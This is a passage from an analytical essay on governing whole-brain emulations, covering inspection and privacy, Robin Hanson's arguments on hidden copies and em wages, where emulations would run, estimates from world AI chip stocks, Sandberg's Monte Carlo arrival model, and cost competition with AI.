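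To protect privacy, Bernabei and colleagues recommend that on-chip monitors collect only limited information, such as snapshots of a model's weights, and not the training data. With an emulation, this would defeat the purpose, because a full snapshot of its synapses and current state is a copy of the person, including every memory. A government that kept such snapshots as evidence would hold thousands of people in storage and could run any of them.

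Inspecting an emulation therefore means searching a person, who may be the victim of the crime under investigation. The inspector could ask the emulation for permission, or ask how its owner treats it, but its testimony might be worthless. The economist Robin Hanson points out in *Extropy* magazine (1994) that somebody could torture an uploaded mind without leaving direct physical evidence. An owner could mistreat a copy, delete it, and show the inspector the untouched original, who would honestly report that nothing had happened.

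### Hanson's argument about hidden emulations

Hanson has long doubted that governments could police emulations. In his *Extropy* article, he says covert copying might continue even under a world government, perhaps with the help of cryptography. He also warns that someone who lost one copy to pirates might end up with millions of enslaved copies "in various hidden corners".

Hanson's blog post *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* argues against minimum wages for emulations, or "ems". If an em cost $10 a year to run but the legal minimum kept its wage at $100, anyone with a secret computer could make large profits from enslaved copies. To catch them, the authorities would have to keep inspecting every object that might contain a computer. Hanson would instead let wages fall until they barely cover the cost of running an em, which would leave little to gain from slavery.

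One objection is that low wages remove only one motive. Some people abuse animals, children and prisoners without profiting, and a person who wanted to hurt an emulation would not care about its wage. Another is that if threats of torture made emulations work harder, competition might favour those who accepted torture voluntarily, even without slavery.

The argument also depends on the size of the computers. In his 1994 article, Hanson imagines an em that needs 10<sup>15</sup> bits of memory, or 125 terabytes, and could fit in a robot body 7 millimetres tall. Today that much memory would fill about 1,600 H100s, and the estimate for a synapse-level emulation is more than 20 times larger. If emulations needed that much hardware, an inspector could ignore most objects that contain a computer and concentrate on data centres and large server rooms. Hanson's pessimism would be justified if the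 hardware shrank to the size of a desktop machine.

In a separate online debate, one participant proposed a voluntary association whose members would accept surprise inspections of their computers and deal only with each other. The association would use force to keep the necessary technology from everyone else. Another participant compared the proposal to surprise inspections of every home for child abuse, which no free society accepts even though the abuse is real. The police can enter a home when they have good reason to suspect abuse, and the public tolerates that they miss some cases. Applying the same standard to emulations would mean accepting that some hidden copies will not be found.

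Hanson suggests a way to make searches less intrusive. *Rules*, the chapter on law in his book *The Age of Em*, describes a police em that exists only for one search. It examines private data in isolation, and outsiders learn only whether it found a violation. Bostrom and Shulman propose a similar digital inspector.

Such an inspector might work well in a large data centre, but a synapse-level em could not run on a suspect's small computer. The police would have to copy the private data to a large machine of their own, and the suspect would have to trust them to delete the copy. The suspect could also give the inspector false data. An AI inspector would need far less hardware, and nobody would have to create a person for each search and end that person's existence afterwards.

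## Economic arguments about where emulations would run and when hardware becomes cheap

Regulators could find emulations much more easily if most ran in a few conspicuous places. Hanson expects this to happen for economic reasons, regardless of the law. In *The Age of Em*, his book about an economy they dominate, most emulations run much faster than humans and crowd into a few dense, hot cities.

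### Why emulations might gather in cities

Many parts of a brain work at the same time, so an operator can speed up an emulation by dividing it among more processors. According to *Scales*, the chapter on speed in Hanson's book, the cost of running an emulation should therefore be nearly proportional to its speed over a wide range, up to a limit that Hanson calls the "top cheap" speed.

He thinks emulations could feasibly run at a million times human speed or more if energy and cooling are cheap enough. Signals on circuit boards travel over a million times faster than those in the fastest nerve fibres. Real neurons usually take at least 20 milliseconds to react, so a program that computed a neuron's firing in 10,000 cycles of the fastest known circuits would also be about a million times faster.

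The estimate based on signal speed assumes a computer the size of a brain. A data centre 150 metres across is about a thousand times as wide, which lowers the estimated maximum to roughly a thousand times human speed. Present hardware falls far short of that maximum, and every published human-scale simulation has run slower than real time.

Slowing an emulation down doesn't cut its hardware cost proportionally. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains that an emulation running at half speed needs half the processing but just as much memory, so once memory is the main cost, slowing it further saves little. Hanson used her figures to estimate that this happens between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed. On AI chips, it happens at much higher speeds. An operator who needs 20,000 H100s for their memory already has enough processing to run the emulation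 at up to five times human speed, and running it more slowly would save only electricity. The operator would therefore prefer a few fast workers to many slow ones.

In *Brain emulation economies* (2015), Hanson argues that most emulations might live in a handful of huge cities, or even just one. He cites research finding that doubling a city's population raises economic output per person by about 10 percent, but also raises the cost of traffic congestion per person by 34 percent. Congestion limits how large human cities can grow. Emulations could meet over communication lines without moving, so they would keep most of the gains and avoid much of the congestion.

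Hanson (2013), in *A Future Of Pipes*, argues that emulation cities could grow large without overheating, even though a city's volume grows faster than the surface through which heat can escape. Engineers could lay pipes in a branching pattern that reaches every part of the city. Each doubling of the city's volume would then require the same additional share of its volume for pipes, while the economic gains from size grow faster than that. Hanson assumes a large supply of cool air or water nearby. Cheap cooling therefore permits large cities and favours sites near water, but emulations would need another reason to cluster.

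### Testing the case for cities

The main reason emulations might run near each other is fast communication, which matters more the faster they think. Suppose two emulations want replies within a tenth of a second of their own experience. At human speed, they could be connected by up to 10,000 kilometres of fibre, since light could travel that far and back in time. At five times human speed the limit is 2,000 kilometres, and at a thousand times it is 10. Emulations on anything like present hardware could therefore work together from different parts of a continent.

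The AI industry offers a rough check on where emulations would run. It already concentrates its chips in enormous sites, though no rule requires it to. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites that hold an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing. The largest are hundreds of kilometres apart, in places such as Indiana, Tennessee and Georgia, rather than together in one city. A regulator doesn't need them to be in one city, because sites that large are easy to find anywhere.

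Hanson's argument is therefore probably right about size but less certain about location. It applies to emulations that earn money by working with others. An owner who wants to extract a secret from an emulation or mistreat it gains nothing from having other emulations nearby.

The case of people who hide emulations for profit is less clear-cut. If each doubling of a city's population raises output per person by 10 percent, a worker in a city a thousand times larger produces about 2.6 times as much. A hidden emulation working alone would not have that advantage, so its owner would probably lose money in the economy Hanson describes, where wages barely cover the cost of hardware.

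If the law successfully limited emulations to a small number, those few could earn much more than they cost to run. Once wages exceeded about 2.6 times the cost of hardware, a hidden site could make a profit despite its isolation. A regulator trying to limit the number of emulations would therefore cause some hidden ones to be created that the market would otherwise discourage.

Future hardware might also make hiding easier. Hanson expects computers from about 2035 to use reversible designs, which waste less energy per operation when they run slowly. Suppose an operator runs *N* processors at speed *s*. If *p* is the price of a processor and *q* is the cost of powering and cooling it at speed 1, then:

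cost per unit of work = (*pN* + *qNs*²) / *Ns* = *p*/*s* + *qs*

Cost per unit of work is lowest when *p* = *qs*², where *p* is the cost of hardware and *qs*² is the cost of energy and cooling at speed *s*. A commercial operator therefore spends half the budget on hardware and half on energy and cooling, and its site would be hot and full of pipes. But an owner who didn't care about cost per unit of work could run the same machines at a tenth of the speed and give off a hundredth of the heat.

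### How many emulations today's chips could run

The world's stock of AI chips limits the number of emulations, wherever they run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Some had not yet been installed, so about 16 million were probably in operation, or 12 million if installation took six months. Epoch AI's more recent *AI chips* puts annual growth in computing capacity at a factor of 2.6. If the stock of 20 million grew by that factor, it would reach 52 million by the end of 2026.

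The table compares emulations that need 20,000 H100s each with distilled ones that need 16. The figure for OpenAI comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The largest site is the one Epoch AI ranked as the largest in June 2025.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Emulations at 20,000 each | Emulations at 16 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single site, June 2025 | 300,000 | 15 | 19,000 |
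| Used by OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 87 | 109,000 |
| World, in operation, end of 2025 | 16 million | 800 | 1 million |
| World, sold by end of 2025 | 20 million | 1,000 | 1.25 million |
| World, end of 2026 (extrapolated) | 52 million | 2,600 | 3.25 million |

Using every AI chip in the world for emulations would mean switching off all other AI. Even then, the chips could run no more synapse-level emulations than a large school has pupils, though they could run more distilled emulations than many capital cities have residents.

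Memory matters more than arithmetic for the first kind, but H100-equivalents don't measure memory. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that the unit compares chips by how many 8-bit operations they can perform, so an H200 counts as one H100, although Epoch AI notes that it has 76 percent more memory. Epoch AI's reconstruction of sales counts about 2 million H200s, and their extra memory would make room for about 76 emulations beyond the thousand in the table.

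A separate estimate based on memory speed comes close to the figures based on H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips shipped since 2022 can together read 70 million terabytes per second from memory. At one spike per second and the 10 to 30 percent efficiency assumed earlier, a human-speed emulation would need 36,000 to 109,000 terabytes per second, so these chips could run about 640 to 1,900 emulations.

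Ownership is also concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of AI computing at the end of 2025. A government that could oversee those five American companies would cover the chips for about 710 of the 1,000 emulations. That is a strong position for the population aim but not for the single-copy aim, because the other owners could still run about 290.

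This scarcity may not last. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it would have room for a million synapse-level emulations by about 2033, even if each one still needed 20,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI doubts that such growth can continue indefinitely, because spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching a trillion dollars a year. Hanson expects much faster growth once emulations can do the work of building more hardware. He thinks their economy might double in a month or less, in which case an annual chip count would be badly out of date by the time it was published.

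### Whether hardware or neuroscience comes last

The number of chips available today matters only if somebody can make an emulation today. If scanning or neuroscience takes another forty years, powerful hardware may already be cheap when the first emulation is made.

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, discuss a similar possibility for AI. They begin with several AI researchers' argument that computers more powerful than a human brain would become cheap within several decades and that the software for human-level AI would probably follow within another twenty years, so human-level AI would probably arrive before 2060. On this argument, hardware keeps getting cheaper while the software is missing. If memory per chip doubled every 2.2 years, an emulation that needed 20,000 chips at the start of a twenty-year wait would need about 37 at the end.

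Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, modelled the order of arrival for emulations. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random many times and counts the outcomes. Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios from these inputs:

- **Level of detail.** He centred this on detailed electrophysiology, with a spread of about one level in either direction, and used it to set the computing power required.
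- **Budget.** The project could spend between $1 million and $1 billion on computing, with every order of magnitude equally likely.
- **Price of computing.** He fitted curves to historical data, assuming that progress eventually levels off.
- **Scanning.** Serious research would start at some point in the next 30 years and take about 10 years, give or take 10.
- **Neuroscience.** This would start at the same time as scanning, but with a spread of 30 years in how long it took.

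The first emulation arrives when the last of the three technologies is ready. Half of the scenarios that produced an emulation did so before 2064, and only 2.4 percent did so before 2040. In a fifth of all scenarios, hardware never became good enough.

Sandberg also tried an older set of data on computing, and a curve that never levels off. The order of arrival changed considerably:

| Data and curve | Hardware last | Scanning last | Neuroscience last | Median arrival |
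|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main data, levelling off | 56% | 8% | 35% | 2064 |
| Older data, levelling off | 32% | 17% | 51% | 2059 |
| Main data, steady exponential | Usually | Rarely | Rarely | 2115 |

When hardware came last, running one emulation took the whole budget of $1 million to $1 billion. Many of these early emulations would use far more energy than a brain, so they would be hard to hide. When scanning or neuroscience came last, $1 million most often bought fewer than a thousand emulations on the first day, but the top quarter of outcomes reached several billion and the top tenth reached 10<sup>16</sup>. Sandberg is unsure how plausible such extremes are.

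Warning time also depends on whether hardware or neuroscience is the last obstacle to emulation. If hardware is last, researchers will be emulating small animals for years before they can afford to emulate a human. If neuroscience is last, a breakthrough could come suddenly in a field that most people had stopped watching. A government would then have to control cheap, widespread hardware almost immediately, but on-chip mechanisms might take most of a decade to spread.

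Sandberg advises treating the predictions with great skepticism, since they largely combine his own guesses. He left memory out of the model because he expected it to become sufficient many years before processing power did. That guess now looks doubtful because event-driven simulation has made memory the larger constraint.

Given the newer hardware estimates, hardware also seems less likely to be the last technology to arrive than his main result implies. At $30,000 per chip, 20,000 H100s cost $600 million, which is within the range of budgets he considered. If that is enough for a human emulation, the hardware already exists, and only the scanning and neuroscience are missing. Hardware could still arrive last if emulations need neurons as detailed as those in the mouse simulation on Fugaku. Simulating a human brain at that level of detail would take 33 million H100s, costing about $1 trillion.

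Researchers who want to emulate people soon also seem more worried about biology. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online discussion that included Sandberg, examined a plan to produce human emulations before 2040 with unlimited funding. The participants began with two possible obstacles. Microscopists might be unable to label enough of the proteins that control how neurons respond, and researchers might fail to build a working cycle of experiment, scan, simulation and correction. One participant estimated a chance of about 70 percent that labeling the proteins would be an obstacle.

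If such a project succeeded early, it would produce emulations while they still needed rare machines. Delaying the research would give people more time to prepare, but emulations would then arrive when suitable machines were more common, unless the delay also slowed hardware progress.

### How quickly an emulation could shrink to 16 chips

Sixteen chips fit in a basement, and Scher and colleagues would leave that many unmonitored. A synapse-level emulation that needs 20,000 H100s would fit on 16 chips if each chip held 1,250 times as much data as an H100, or 100 terabytes. Memory per chip would have to double a little over ten times to reach that level.

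Supercomputer memory grew 540-fold between the leading Japanese machine of 2004 and El Capitan in 2024, or one doubling every 2.2 years. If memory per chip grew equally fast, ten doublings from the H100's release in 2022 would take about 23 years, and the 16-chip emulation would arrive around 2045.

The answer is sensitive to the rate, as these variations show:

| Assumption | Years from 20,000 chips to 16 |
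|---|---|
| Memory doubles every 2.2 years | 23 |
| Every 1.6 years, as on Nvidia's best AI chips from 2022 to 2025 | 17 |
| Every 5.4 years, as on its best gaming cards over roughly the same period | 56 |
| Every 2.2 years, with software that needs a tenth of the data | 15 |
| Every 4.4 years, if progress in memory halves | 45 |

Better software would shorten the wait for cheap hardware only if it reduced the amount of data an emulation has to store. Successful distillation would eliminate the wait. A tenfold reduction in data would shorten it by about seven years, but the figure of 20,000 chips already assumes that engineers can delete many of the weaker synapses, so a further tenfold reduction may be hard to achieve.

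Memory prices could delay cheap emulations, because fitting more memory on a chip doesn't make an emulation cheaper if each gigabyte costs more. Somala (2026) estimates in *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* that high-bandwidth memory rose from 52 percent of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025. Prices then jumped in early 2026 as demand outran supply. If the price per gigabyte doubles, the cost of an emulation is set back by one doubling, or 2.2 years. A shortage would have to last much longer, or keep getting worse, to delay cheap emulations by decades.

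A regulator could avoid revising the limit every few years by expressing it in bytes, because a synapse-level emulation that needs 1.6 petabytes today will still need 1.6 petabytes on the chips of 2045. But if desktop memory starts at 32 gigabytes and doubles every 2.2 years, it would pass the 1,280-gigabyte limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues after about 12 years, and could hold a whole emulation after 34, around 2060. Sandberg's median date for the first human emulation is shortly after that, so if both estimates are right, home computers could hold an emulation by about the time anyone knew how to make one.

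### If emulations cannot compete with AI

Hanson expects emulations to dominate the economy once renting one costs much less than a human needs to live on. Today it would cost far more. An emulation running on 20,000 H100s would cost $40,000 an hour at $2 an hour per chip. Even if it ran at five times human speed, the equivalent of an hour of human work would cost $8,000. The cost may be rising, since Epoch AI reports that the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 percent in 2026.

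Emulations would face stronger competition from AI than from human workers. The same 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a large AI model, each serving many users at once. Even a distilled emulation running on 8 to 16 H100s would need roughly 60 to 110 times as much hardware as it takes to serve one user of a shared AI model. This gap would probably widen as AI algorithms improved.

Hanson argues in *Can Human-Like Software Win?* that it is less obvious than most people think that other software will beat human-like software. Artificial hardware has improved rapidly while the software in human brains has had to run on biological hardware, so comparing humans with computers partly compares their hardware. This is a fair point about the quality of the brain's software, but the figures above compare emulations and AI on the same chips, and the emulation does very badly. It would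 have to do something that AI can't, and few employers would pay thousands of dollars an hour for that.

If AI can still do the same work for less, limiting the number of emulations becomes easier where the worry is cheap labour. Nobody would build a workforce of a million emulations, so a strict limit might never be tested. Some people would still want emulations for other reasons, such as surviving their own deaths, but at $40,000 an hour, running one continuously would cost $350 million a year, which very few could afford.

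A cheaper AI model cannot substitute for an emulation in an election, where the law counts people. If copies could vote after one hour of experience, a million votes from distilled emulations would cost about $32 million in computing, which a national election campaign could afford. The population aim would therefore still need rules about who counts as a voter, even if employers never wanted emulations.

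Low commercial demand would help less with the single-copy aim. Fewer companies would pay for scans, so thieves would have fewer files to steal. But people who want to harm an emulation, or question it in secret, don't need it to outperform an AI model. The AI industry's spending on chips would also help them by leaving more powerful second-hand hardware on the market every year. And with so few legitimate emulations, a government might never pay for an inspection system to look for hidden ones.
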